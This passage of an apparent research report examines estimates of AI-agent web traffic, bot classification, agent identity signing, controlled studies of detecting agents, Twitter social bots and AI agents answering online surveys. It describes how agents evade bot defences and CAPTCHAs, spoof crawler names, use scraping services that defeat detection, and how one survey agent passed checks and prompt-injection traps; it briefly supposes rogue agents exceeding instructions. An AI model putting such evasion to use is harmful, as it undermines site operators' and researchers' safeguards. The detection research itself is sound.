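A log entry shows the address a request came from, the name the client gives itself and technical details of the connection. If the website also runs the company's script in its pages, the company can track cursor movements. The company then sorts requests into roughly four groups.

| Group | Example | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People | a reader using a browser | no sign of automation |
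| Declared crawlers | GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI | name, checked against known addresses |
| User-directed software | ChatGPT Agent filling in a form for a customer | name, address, signature or browser behaviour |
| Undeclared automation | a scraper posing as the Chrome browser | fixed rules and statistical scoring |

Cloudflare scores requests from 1 to 99. Fixed rules assign a 1 to requests that are almost certainly automated, and a machine-learning model produces most of the other scores. Cloudflare's *Bot classes* defines requests with scores below 30 as bot traffic and the rest as human. An update to the model can therefore change the measured share of bot traffic, even if the traffic stays the same.

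Some sessions don't fit any one group. *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* (Lee and Elmore) describes shoppers who browse a store themselves and then hand the checkout to an assistant. In Cloudflare's data, behaviour often shifts from human to agent and back within a session.

The estimated share of traffic from agents depends most on whether software that acts at a user's request is counted. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) divides AI-driven traffic into training crawlers (67.5% in 2025), scrapers that fetch current information for AI products (31.9%), and agents that navigate pages, fill in forms and make purchases (the remaining 0.6% or so). But ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question, sent 31.8% of AI-driven traffic alone. Counting it as an agent would raise the agents' share to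 about 32%.

### The headline figures of 2026

On 3 June, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, posted that bots were sending 57.5% of requests for web content. He called the classification "a bit messy", according to Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026). But TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which also uses Cloudflare's data, puts the bot share for June at 34.8% and concludes that people still account for most traffic.

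Prince's figure is a share of requests for HTML pages, while the lower one is a share of all requests, including those for the images and scripts that a page loads. Many crawlers skip those extra files. Together, the two shares imply that people's browsers send about 2.5 times as many requests per page as bots do.

Neither figure is a share for agents, because the total includes search engines, monitoring tools and ordinary scrapers. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) nevertheless presents the crossing of 50% as a milestone for "agent traffic". Cloudflare labels some AI crawling "user action", which its *2025 Year in Review* (2025) defines as access to web content for a task a user directed. TechnologyChecker puts this category at 3.66% of AI crawling in the third quarter of 2026. AI bots sent about 34% of bot traffic, and bots sent 35.5% of all requests. If these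 shares can be multiplied, declared user-directed software sent roughly 0.4% of all requests.

News reports often misstate what a percentage is a share of. PPC Land (2026) reports that bots account for 57.4% of HTML traffic and that training crawlers account for 50.6% "of the total". If both figures were shares of HTML traffic, all other bots would make up less than 7% of it. The 50.6% is almost certainly a share of AI crawling, since Cloudflare puts training at 52% of crawler requests in June.

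HUMAN Security's figures have a similar problem. In MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* (2026), HUMAN Security's chief executive says that about 2% of the online traffic the company observed was agentic. According to the company's report, agents made up 1.7% of *AI-driven* traffic in December 2025, which is much less traffic than 2% of everything the company observed.

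The 13% figure comes from 51Degrees, a data company that analysed three billion visits to its clients' sites in the year to 29 May 2026. It found that AI bots generated 13% of sessions in May, up from 8% a year earlier. *Amazon and Meta AI bots account for most website visits* (Brooker, 2026) reports the data accurately, but its headline is wrong. Amazon's and Meta's bots generated about 7% of all sessions, which was most of the sessions from the 72 bots that 51Degrees classed as AI-related.

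Those 72 include AhrefsBot, a marketing crawler, and BingBot, Microsoft's search crawler. On 29 May these two generated more than a fifth of the AI-bot sessions, and without them the AI-bot share of traffic would fall from 13% to about 10%. The list excludes Google's main crawler because nobody outside Google can tell whether it is collecting pages for ordinary search or for AI. Benjamin (2026), in *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic*, adds that disguised scrapers working for AI companies would appear as other bots or as people.

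Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index* covers more than 5,000 websites that use the company's analytics. Bots make 35% of visits to these sites, and 28% of bot visits are AI-related, so AI bots make about 10% of all visits. Agents that use a real web browser to complete tasks for a person have their own category, which is not among the 15 busiest. The 15th makes 0.2% of bot visits, so these agents make at most 0.07% of all visits. Like the telescope researchers' data, the index includes a noticeable amount of traffic from Known Agents itself. The company's testing bot makes 5.5% of bot visits, more than ChatGPT-User.

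DataDome uses the word "agent" more loosely. It recorded nearly 25 billion "AI agent" requests in the third quarter of 2026, half of them from two Meta crawlers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*). Agentic browsers, the category closest to this report's definition of an agent, sent 58.2 million requests in September, or about 0.7% of the quarter's monthly average.

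| Measured by | Figure | Share of what | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, June 2026 | 57.5% | requests for web pages | all automation |
| Cloudflare, June 2026 | 34.8% | all requests | all automation |
| 51Degrees, May 2026 | 13% | web sessions | 72 "AI-related" bots |
| Known Agents | 35% | visits to its panel | all bots |
| Known Agents | at most 0.07% | visits to its panel | agents using a browser |
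| HUMAN Security, December 2025 | 1.7% | AI-driven traffic | agents and agentic browsers |
| DataDome, September 2026 | about 0.7% | "AI agent" requests | agentic browsers |

Each company's figures also depend on who its customers are, so they can't be taken as estimates for the whole internet. OpenAI sent about 69% of the AI-driven traffic that HUMAN Security observed in 2025, but its bots made up less than 1% of 51Degrees' AI-bot sessions. More than 95% of HUMAN Security's AI-driven traffic went to retail, media and travel sites. Osmonbekov reports that agents send 70% of the commands that retrieve data through the programming interface of Stripe, a payments company.

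### Growth from almost nothing

Headlines reported that agent traffic had grown by nearly 8,000% in a year. The figure comes from HUMAN Security, which measured growth of 7,851%, to about 80 times the earlier level. The company notes that the growth started from "a very low base". Agents made 170 of every 10,000 AI-driven requests in December 2025. If the company compared that month with December 2024, agents made only about two requests in the earlier month for every 10,000 AI-driven requests in the later one.

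Traffic from training crawlers grew by only 136% between January and December, but that added far more requests than agents did. Agents accounted for less than 3% of the year's increase in AI-driven requests.

A change to one product can also sharply shift traffic in such a small category. DataDome's count of agentic-browser requests rose from 12.5 million in August to 58.2 million in September, and a third of the September total came from Muse, a Meta agent that became fully available on 22 September. Traffic from the browser Comet fell by 65% between July and September. Companies disagree about the trend. HUMAN Security says agent traffic kept rising in early 2026, whereas Akamai, another content delivery network, saw it fall in nearly every industry after the Cyber Week sales of late 2025.

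Some jumps in measured bot traffic come from changes in how it is classified. On 24 September 2026, the share of traffic that Cloudflare classified as bots rose by about two points worldwide, and it also jumped that day in the United States, Germany and Singapore. TechnologyChecker reasonably suspects a change in classification, since actual traffic patterns in unrelated countries are unlikely to shift on the same date. Anthropic's share of traffic from verified bots rose from below 2.53% in May to 12.69% in June, probably because Cloudflare had begun to recognise one of Anthropic's bots.

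All four main publishers sell products that become more attractive as bot traffic grows. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) announces tools for charging automated visitors, and its *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) adds controls for personal agents. HUMAN Security sells a product for managing agents, 51Degrees sells bot protection and payment, and Known Agents sells analytics and blocking tools. As with the botnet estimates, this shows only a motive to exaggerate. HUMAN Security's report includes the low base and the 1.7% figure, which many articles about it left out.

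### From requests to agents

Even a perfect classification would give only a number of requests. To convert it, an analyst needs to know how many requests each agent makes:

agents = requests / average requests per agent

A log total of one million agent requests could come from 1,000 agents making 1,000 requests each or from 100,000 agents making ten each.

Published values for the divisor vary widely. Information Age reports Prince's example of a shopping agent that visits 5,000 sites where a person would visit a handful. A researcher quoted in IBM's *The web's top user?* says that one question to a research agent sets off about 20 searches. *Global Bot & LLM Traffic*, from Known Agents' earlier site Dark Visitors, gives a measured average of 4.5 pages and 23 minutes per agent session.

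| Requests per agent | Agents behind a million requests |
|---|---|
| 4.5 (Dark Visitors' average) | about 222,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 |
| 20 (IBM's research agent) | 50,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5,000 (Prince's shopping agent) | 200 |

The three published values use slightly different units. Prince's counts sites, IBM's counts searches, and Dark Visitors' average covers only sessions that the company recognised as agents. An agent that visits ten websites may appear as ten sessions. A browser also loads many files for each page, so 4.5 pages could produce hundreds of requests in a log that records every file.

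The two extremes imply that either 12.9 million or 11,600 agents made DataDome's 58.2 million agentic-browser requests in September. If each agent ran for 23 minutes, about 6,900 or about six were running at once, on average. Both estimates cover only traffic to DataDome's customers, and the request total gives no reason to prefer either one.

Shares of requests are misleading in the same way. If half of all requests come from agents that make 5,000 each and half come from people who make five each, there are 1,000 people for every agent. As with worm probes, the number of requests can grow without the number of agents growing.

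Logs also miss some agents. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) describes agents that never open pages themselves but use an outside scraping service to fetch them. The website then records the service's visit. One service may work for thousands of agents, and some advertise that they can defeat bot detection.

### Declared names and false ones

The simplest way to recognise a bot is by its *user-agent string*, a line of text that identifies the client, but anyone can copy another client's string. According to TechnologyChecker, 78.6% of requests from the bots that Cloudflare detects are labelled as Chrome, compared with 68.3% of requests from people.

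A website can check an agent's declared name against the IP addresses that its operator publishes. It can also use a reverse DNS lookup to find the domain name registered for an address and check whether that domain belongs to the operator. HUMAN Security's *AI Crawler Spoofing Exposed* (2025) used operators' published network information to check two weeks of requests from July 2025 made under the names of 16 AI crawlers and scrapers, and found that 5.7% used those names falsely.

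| Declared name | False requests |
|---|---|
| All 16 names | 5.7%, or 1 in 18 |
| ChatGPT-User | 16.5%, or about 1 in 6 |
| MistralAI-User | 1 in 38 |
| Perplexity-User | 1 in 89 |

Counting ChatGPT-User requests by name alone would have overstated genuine traffic by about 20%, because 2 million false requests arrived each day alongside 10.1 million genuine ones. False requests under all 16 names totaled just over 2 million a day, so nearly all of them used this name. Their number stayed almost constant while genuine traffic rose and fell, which suggests that they came from a few long-running campaigns. The overall share of requests that were false could therefore easily have been very different in another fortnight or with another set of customers.

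Most of the impostors used the same Microsoft cloud network as the genuine client, and some used addresses just outside the published ranges. Checking only the network would therefore have let most of them through.

These rates cover only clients that falsely claim to be a known bot, so they don't count bots that claim to be people. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of changing its declared names and network routes to reach sites that had blocked it. Perplexity disputed the analysis, arguing in part that Cloudflare had misinterpreted requests triggered by users.

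Address lists also work better for crawlers than for agents. A crawler usually works for one company and runs on that company's servers. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* points out that agents act for individual users, often through remote browsers rented from outside companies. The address then identifies the rental service at best. An agent in a laptop browser uses a home connection, which no operator could list.

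### Signed requests

Cryptographic signing doesn't depend on addresses. Under Web Bot Auth, a method Cloudflare announced in 2025, an operator keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key. The agent's software signs each request with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. An impostor can copy the agent's name but can't produce a valid signature without the private key. HUMAN Security verifies ChatGPT Agent this way.

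Few other agents sign their requests, and none of the other products in the index by Staufer and colleagues did. DataDome found that 80% of AI agents rely on user-agent strings alone, without signatures, published address lists or reverse DNS. The figure is apparently a share of products, so it doesn't give the share of traffic that a website could verify. *FP-Agent* (2026) notes that self-identification remains voluntary and that even harmless operators may not use it consistently. It takes controlled tests to establish whether websites can recognise the remaining agents by *fingerprinting*, which uses technical features of their connections and browsers.

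A signature also identifies whoever holds the key, which is usually a company. A million signed requests from ChatGPT Agent could come from one customer or from 100,000. Payment schemes may provide more detail. Akamai describes two, KYAPay and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol. With KYAPay, an approved agent receives a token that it sends with each request. With Visa's protocol, the merchant learns who the user is and how they will pay, so it could count the customers who use agents, but not the agents each customer runs.

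### Identifiers for individual agents

Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose giving agents persistent identifiers that websites could verify cryptographically. They would start with operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water, where they say almost no data on agent activity exist. They want governments to agree on compatible standards before companies settle on incompatible ones, and to require or encourage infrastructure operators to adopt the agreed standards. They also call for ways to match identifiers across organisations, and for research on doing so without exposing users' private activity.

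If each instance had its own identifier, a website could count agents directly, without guessing how many requests each one makes. Two websites that pooled their records could also recognise an agent that visited both, which would remove the matching errors that make capture–recapture unreliable. But the count would depend on how identifiers were issued. A fleet that shared one identifier would be counted as a single agent, while an agent that received a new identifier for every session would be counted again each time it returned.

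Identifiers could help websites trace some rogue agents. An authorised agent that exceeds its instructions would probably keep signing its requests, so the affected website would know which company to contact. An attacker would leave out the identifier and pose as a person, and a self-sustaining agent could do the same.

Even among cooperative operators, the count would depend on how many take part. Suppose a website recorded 600 identified agents this year and 900 next year. The number of agents might have grown by half, or it might have stayed at 1,000 while the share carrying identifiers rose from 60% to 90%.

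## Controlled tests of telling agents from people and scripts

Companies that analyse web traffic publish how many requests they attribute to agents, but seldom their error rates. Researchers can measure such errors by sending agents, scripts and people to a test website, because they know what each visitor is. Several teams did this in 2026, and their classifiers recognised familiar agents almost perfectly, but the tests included so few people that the false-positive rates remain uncertain.

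In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) set up ten websites, nine of them protected by one or more bot defences. They sent 12 tools to the sites: six agents, three simple scrapers and three programs for scripting a browser. Of 1,449 visits, 1,383 produced usable data. Only 40 visits were human, and the researchers made all of them on two Linux laptops.

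In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tried to identify which agent was visiting. Six agents each made 30 runs through seven pages with small tasks, such as finding a button that appears only when the pointer is over a panel. Thirty people did the same tasks, and three traditional crawlers made 30 visits each.

*FP-Agent* describes a larger test, in which seven agents booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum, with about 1,000 runs each. For comparison, 56 students contributed 546 sessions from their own computers.

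### Four kinds of signal

A website can examine a visitor's connection before a page loads. The IP address shows which network the visitor uses, and the opening message of an encrypted connection lists the encryption methods the visitor's software supports. These features often make an agent in a data centre easy to spot, but an agent in a user's own browser has the user's address and much the same encryption settings.

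Browser consistency means the details a browser reports fit together. In the *FP-Agent* tests, ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported running on a Mac but pasted text with the Windows keyboard shortcut.

In the same tests, agents that typed key by key paused for less than 10 milliseconds between keystrokes on average, much less than the students did.

The pattern of choices is what a visitor clicks, reads and skips. Kang and colleagues tested six agents, and only two clicked the hidden button.

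| Signal | Fayolle and colleagues (accuracy) | Kang and colleagues (accuracy) | *FP-Agent* (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address | 59.6% | – | – |
| Encryption settings | 45.4% | 76.7% | – |
| Request headers | – | 82.0% | – |
| Browser details | 93.1% | – | 0.82 |
| Timing of requests | – | 85.7% | – |
| Behaviour on the page | – | 100% | 0.9994 |
| All signals in the study | 99.3% | 100% | 1.0 |

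The columns are not directly comparable because each team tested different visitors. Within each study, connection features performed worst, since different agents often run on similar machines. Kang and colleagues' classifier never identified Gemini's agent from encryption settings or headers alone, because these were almost identical to those of the Claude and ChatGPT agents.

Behaviour is the best signal, but it takes time to collect. After three requests, Kang and colleagues' combined classifier had an F1 score only slightly above 0.6.

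The classifier's perfect final score may also be partly due to the test pages. Four of the six agents skipped the last task in all 30 runs, and the classifier's inputs included which pages a visitor had opened. An ordinary website has no fixed list of pages to complete, so this clue would not exist there.

### Getting past a defence

Two agents got past every defence that Fayolle and colleagues tried, including puzzles meant to stop bots. They were OpenClaw, with both models tested, and Claude for Chrome, with one of two. But a classifier that used all the signals told nearly all the tools from one another and from people, with about two mistakes per test of roughly 274 visits.

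These results are compatible because the tasks differ. The researchers' classifier was trained on labelled visits by the same tools, and its mistakes had no consequences. A commercial defence has to classify unfamiliar visitors, and blocking people loses customers.

Stealth features often made agents easier to recognise. When the cloud version of Browser Use ran in stealth mode, 98% of its IP addresses belonged to known data centres, compared with 2% in normal mode, and two defences that had let it through in normal mode blocked it. Crawl4AI's stealth mode added inconsistent browser details and failed two checks that its normal mode had passed, although it passed one that had stopped the normal mode. Only two products were tested this way, so it's unclear how general the effect is.

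The number of visitors a defence blocks is a poor measure of how many are bots. Cloudflare's free bot protection let through even cURL, a simple download tool that is identified by name in its requests, probably because the requests came from a university network with a good reputation. Some of the blocks that Fayolle and colleagues recorded were the agent's own refusals. Claude for Chrome declined to solve one puzzle 20 times. In the *FP-Agent* tests, Cloudflare's free tools fully blocked one of seven agents, which is listed in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots.

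### Agent or script?

Many detectors have only two categories, human and bot. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four such detectors and tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled a browser.

| Type of two-category detector | Agent sessions labelled human |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 39.1% |
| Transformer for tabular data | 34.5% |
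| Random forest | 30.0% |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 0% |

A website that counted agents as "bots" could therefore miss more than a third of them or none, depending on the detector. When the researchers added a third category for agents, the detectors found every agent and produced no false alarms.

The human recordings came from a separate dataset of people solving CAPTCHAs, while Claude filled in forms and read articles, so the detectors may partly have learned to tell these activities apart. The researchers simulated the bots, drawing their features from distributions they had chosen.

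The signal is also not specific to agents. Claude acted through Playwright, a common browser automation tool that moves the pointer straight to its target without the trail of movements a hand produces. An ordinary Playwright script would also lack those movements. The experiment is therefore good evidence that websites can detect this kind of automation, but weak evidence that they can tell whether a language model is controlling the browser.

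Fayolle and colleagues provide better evidence on scripts, because they ran 300 real visits with Playwright and two similar tools. Their classifier separated these visits from those of agents, but it relied on details such as screen size and default settings. It might well mistake a script with an agent's settings for that agent.

An agent's language model can sometimes be identified from the agent's behavior. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) connected 14 models to the same harness and gave each model 1,050 tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon. Using only the agents' timing and choices, their classifier identified the model with an average F1 score of about 0.75, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. The score was 0.96 for the most easily identified model. After only ten actions, the average was 0.27.

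No people or scripts took part in that experiment, so it can't show whether these traces would separate an agent from either.

### Agents on company computers

A detector installed on a computer can see which program opened a connection and what else that program started. *Detecting Shadow AI*, published in November 2026, tests whether this information is enough to find agents that an employer has not approved. Canale and Soulis wrote 12 artificial agents and compared them with nine harmless workloads on one Windows laptop, repeating the test five times.

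Three of the harmless programs were "behavioural twins". They ran the same code as an agent, with the same connections and commands, but contacted an ordinary online service instead of a language model.

| Detector | Agents missed (of 12) | Harmless workloads flagged (of 9) | Agents it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 12 | 0 | all, because none was a known product |
| Behaviour of common scripting programs | 3 | 4 | one with a local model, one controlling a browser, one under a changed program name |
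| Behaviour of any program | 2 | 4 | one with a local model, one controlling a browser |
| Agent Detector, which also identifies the remote service | 0 | 0 | none in most runs |

Both behavioural rules wrongly flagged all three twins and a routine software installation. Agent Detector, the study's program, avoided these mistakes because it checked whether the remote service was a language model. It still missed two of the 12 agents, each in two of five runs. With administrator rights, it missed one of them in all five.

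Three further cases tested known weaknesses. Agent Detector missed an agent that reached its model through an unlisted intermediary, but the behavioural rules caught the agent. All the detectors missed an agent that had finished after five seconds and one that ran inside a Linux environment on the same laptop.

The authors had also corrected Agent Detector after earlier versions failed some of these tests, so its score partly shows whether the corrections worked. They say the figures "describe the bench, not a population".

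Outside the laboratory, the program scans once an hour, whereas in the tests it scanned within seconds of an agent starting. When an agent used its connection intermittently, only 15 of 40 randomly timed scans detected it. If such an agent worked for ten minutes, an hourly scan would have about a 6% chance of finding it. For an agent that ran for five seconds, the chance would be at best one in 720.

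Missing short runs is less of a problem for a count of the live population. If 720 five-second agents ran in an hour, an average of one would be running at any moment, so a scan at a random time would find one on average. The scans would still badly undercount the footprint, and they would miss live agents that are between connections or that use a service the program can't identify.

### New tasks, new agents and new versions

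Most of these classifiers faced only agents they had already seen, doing tasks they had already seen. Scores fell when researchers relaxed either condition.

*FP-Agent* trained a classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third. The F1 score for behaviour alone dropped from 0.9994 to between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on which task was held out. Adding browser details kept it between 0.93 and 0.97, but the test used the same browsers as the training data.

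Lugoloobi and colleagues tested how well the classifier recognized unfamiliar agents by leaving one model out of the training data. They measured how often the classifier rated a session from the unknown model as less familiar than one from a known model, so guessing would score 0.5. Most results were above 0.6, and the highest was 0.84, for GPT-5.4. ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify when it was in the training data, but it scored as low as 0.38 when left out. In that case, the classifier usually rated its sessions as more familiar than those from models it had trained on.

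Identification of known models fell to near chance when the harness changed, but training on both harnesses brought the F1 score back up to between 0.74 and 0.81. A website would therefore need training examples of each combination of model and harness, and anyone can create a new combination.

Some fingerprints carry over between studies, but others differ. ChatGPT Agent reported the same screen size and the same unusual number of processor cores, 13, to both Fayolle and colleagues and the *FP-Agent* team. It pasted its text in the *FP-Agent* tests, whereas the ChatGPT agent tested by Kang and colleagues, which used a newer model, typed each character. Skyvern used Microsoft Edge in one study and identified itself as Chrome in another, probably because one team used the cloud service and the other the open-source version. Fayolle and colleagues noticed changes in several tools during their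 study, even though it included only a month of active testing.

The human groups are narrow too. Everyone in the study by Kang and colleagues used the same laptop, so the classifier could recognise people partly by recognising that computer. Removing features that might identify the machine lowered the F1 score for recognising people from encryption settings from 0.97 to 0.84. The students in the *FP-Agent* study used their own computers, which is more realistic. None of the studies recruited people who rely on screen readers or other assistive software, which, like agents, can fill in fields or move around a page without a mouse.

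Fayolle and colleagues also tested their classifier on real traffic by leaving their websites open for about three more months. They found no clear match with any of the agents they had studied. This is weak evidence about how common these agents are, because the sites were unadvertised and gave an agent no reason to visit. Most of the visitors were crawlers and scanners that never ran the page's script, so the classifier received few browser details.

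### Which error rates could support a count

Estimating the share of a website's visitors that are agents requires the detector's false-positive rate, which is how often it mistakes people for agents, measured on people who resemble those visitors. If a test on a small group produces no false positives, the true rate could still fall anywhere in a wide range. For each test, the table shows the highest rate consistent with zero false positives at 95% confidence.

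| Study | Non-agents in the test | Highest compatible false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Choudhary and colleagues | about 154 human recordings | 1.9% |
| *FP-Agent* | about 109 student sessions | 2.7% |
| Fayolle and colleagues | 40 visits by the researchers | 7% |
| Kang and colleagues | 30 people | 10% |
| *Detecting Shadow AI* | 9 harmless workloads | 28% |

Even these limits are optimistic, because they are valid only if the test group is typical and the sessions are independent, and several sessions came from the same student or researcher.

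Suppose a detector catches every agent and flags 30% of a website's sessions. If its false-positive rate is between zero and 2.7%, agents make up between 28% and 30% of sessions, which is precise enough for most purposes. If it flags only 3% of sessions, with the same false-positive range, agents could make up anywhere from 0.3% to 3%.

On most websites, agents are probably even rarer. In Known Agents' data, agents that use a browser make at most 0.07% of visits. Of a million visits, at most 700 would be by such agents, while a false-positive rate of 2.7% would produce about 27,000 false alarms. None of these experiments had nearly as many agent-free sessions as the roughly 380,000 needed to measure a false-positive rate of about 0.1% precisely.

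A company is better able to count agents than a website is, because it can inspect every computer that a detector flags and remove the false alarms. It could then report a reliable minimum number of agents. To estimate the total, it would also have to measure how many agents the detector misses, for example by secretly running test agents on a random sample of its computers.

Tracing a single incident is easier. If a website's owner knows from other evidence that an agent was responsible, the risk of mistaking a person for an agent no longer matters. Kang and colleagues' classifier made no errors in 180 agent runs, so its true error rate is probably below 2% for the same versions of those six agents on the same pages. On other websites, a match is better treated as a lead, which the agent's provider could check against its own logs. A classifier that can identify only six agents will attribute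 the incident to one of them even if a seventh was responsible.

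## Automated accounts on social networks, surveys and agent-only platforms

In the controlled tests, classifiers improved as they recorded more of a visitor's behaviour. An account on a social network can leave a record of months or years, and researchers used such records to estimate the share of automated accounts years before language models could run them. The question of how many accounts are automated now also arises on survey platforms, which pay people for their answers, and on a forum meant only for agents.

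### Social bots on Twitter

Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017), in *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, estimated that 9% to 15% of active accounts on Twitter (now X) were *social bots*, or accounts controlled by software. They counted an account as active if it had at least 200 tweets in total and 90 in the three months from October 2015. About 14 million English-language accounts met this standard. The estimate excludes less active accounts, so it is not a share of all Twitter accounts.

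The team's classifier calculated 1,150 features of each account, covering its profile, its contacts, and the timing, wording and sentiment of its tweets. It combined the outputs of 100 decision trees into a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for accounts that looked more like bots. The team trained it on about 15,000 bots that decoy accounts had attracted and 16,000 accounts of verified people. Among accounts like these, a randomly chosen bot scored higher than a randomly chosen person about 95% of the time.

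The decoys had caught those bots years earlier, so the team also tested the classifier on newer ones. They sampled 300 accounts from each tenth of the score distribution and labelled all 3,000 by hand. The classifier's performance fell from 95% to 85%, then rose to 94% once the new labels were added to the training data. But two people who labelled the same account agreed only 75% of the time, so the labels must have contained many errors.

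Newer bots also scored around 0.6, whereas older ones had clustered near 0.9. Counting bots requires a threshold on this scale. Varol and colleagues chose the one that best separated labelled bots from labelled people, and repeated this for models trained on different mixtures of simple and sophisticated bots. Their estimates ranged from 9% to 15% depending on the mixture. This range is not a margin of error, and the true share could fall outside it if a kind of bot was missing from every mixture.

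The first version of the classifier would have labelled about 86% of the 14 million accounts correctly. The 14% it would have mislabelled is about as large as the share of bots that the team wanted to measure. False alarms and missed bots partly cancel in a total, but correcting for them requires knowing each error rate separately. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022) reports estimates of spam accounts from roughly 9% to 21% across studies. The overlap between this range and the bot share is only limited evidence that the bot share is right, because people can send spam and many bots don't.

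A public version of the classifier, later called Botometer, became a standard tool in social science. In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested it on 4,134 accounts from three sets of known bots and two sets of known people, recording scores in English and German for three months. The scores were imprecise, especially in German, and varied over time, so a fixed threshold could produce different bot shares for the same accounts.

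Botometer's developers continued to revise it. *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media* reports that version 4 scored 99% on the measure above when separating bots from people in tests, but still warns of misclassified accounts. The improvement answers only part of the criticism, because the measure does not depend on a threshold and so does not show where to set one for a new language or a new year.

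Language models have probably made the text features much less useful. Many older bots repeated templates, while a model can give each account its own style and write replies that fit the conversation. Timing and contacts do not depend on wording, but an operator can vary those too. The labels "human" and "bot" also fit worse than they did in 2017, since neither describes an account where a person chooses the topics and a model writes the posts.

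### Agents that answer surveys

Survey platforms give people a direct financial reason to use agents. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an agent that evaded detection 99.8% of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. That result shows what an agent can do but not how many people use one.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, complain that the debate mixes up three things: people who ask a chatbot for help with an answer, agents that complete a survey after a person gives them the link, and agents that keep their own place in a panel and take surveys with no human involvement. The last is much harder to do, because platforms such as Prolific track each participant's identity, devices and history. (One of the authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it.)

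The largest prevalence study is Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues' *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026). It recruited 5,200 respondents through ten platforms and automatically checked the environment in which each respondent took the survey. The check flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and 1% or fewer everywhere else.

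Even the MTurk figure probably includes few language-model agents. The flagged answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, which is typical of old scripted bots. When the researchers gave the same survey to three AI chatbots, the chatbots did better than people on nearly all measures, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*

Retraction Watch also reports that, in the team's test, the check caught all 125 surveys that AI had completed and flagged none of the 124 that people had completed. A test on 124 people is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 2.4%, but on platforms where the check flagged only 1% of respondents, the rate can't be much above 1%. Agents of the kinds that the check recognises therefore make up between zero and about 1% of respondents on those platforms.

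Prolific built the check, paid for the study and employs two of its authors. Westwood objects that outsiders cannot test the check because Prolific has not released it.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) reported higher figures in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, and published their methods and data. They tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, then kept the five that caught many agents and few people. One looked for typing that was too fast or too even, and another for correct answers to questions that almost nobody can answer. Two were prompt injections in transparent text, and the last was reCAPTCHA, Google's automated scoring of visitors. They counted respondents who failed any of the five as possible AI.

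| Source of respondents | Number | Failed the typing test | Failed any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |

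Subtracting the false alarm rate found in person would leave about 4% for Prolific and 40% for MTurk, though Prolific's rate did not differ significantly from the in-person rate. Even these figures probably overestimate the share of agents, because people at home can fail a test by looking up an answer or pasting one from a chatbot, whereas the people in the validation group sat with a research assistant.

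This may explain most of the gap between the two studies. Gordon and colleagues looked for software taking the survey, while Zhang and colleagues counted anyone who behaved unlike a supervised person. On the typing test alone, Prolific's rate of 1.5% (three respondents) is close to the other study's result. Both studies also found that MTurk was by far the worst platform, which is some evidence that Prolific's funding did not determine the outcome. MTurk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

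CloudResearch, which runs two of the platforms in the table, gives a much lower figure. Robinson's *The Bots Have Arrived* reports that the company has detected fully autonomous agents, but in less than 0.1% of traffic. The post does not define traffic or estimate how many agents the company might miss. CloudResearch sells access to survey participants, so it has an interest in a low number, unlike sellers of bot protection, who benefit from a high one.

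Chatbot use by human participants is better documented. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with records of 712,930 survey submissions. ChatGPT had contributed to 1.0% of the submissions, though 68% of the workers had used it for at least one. Twenty-one workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The 1.0% figure could be too high for Prolific as a whole, because all 408 workers used ChatGPT at least weekly, or too low, because many also used other AI services that the study could not observe.

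Rates can be far higher on particular tasks. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. Many of their answers seemed to come from a language model. A researcher who took that page as typical would greatly overestimate AI use on the platform.

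### Why low counts may not last

Zhang and colleagues doubt that many sophisticated agents escaped their tests, partly because evasion was expensive. The only agent that always escaped detection had a designer who knew the tests in advance and could practise on them. It took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that took people 8.2 minutes and paid $1. With a person's help, the commercial agent ChatGPT Atlas also passed all five tests in a third of its runs and Manus in about 3%, although a flaw in the survey's design may have made this easier.

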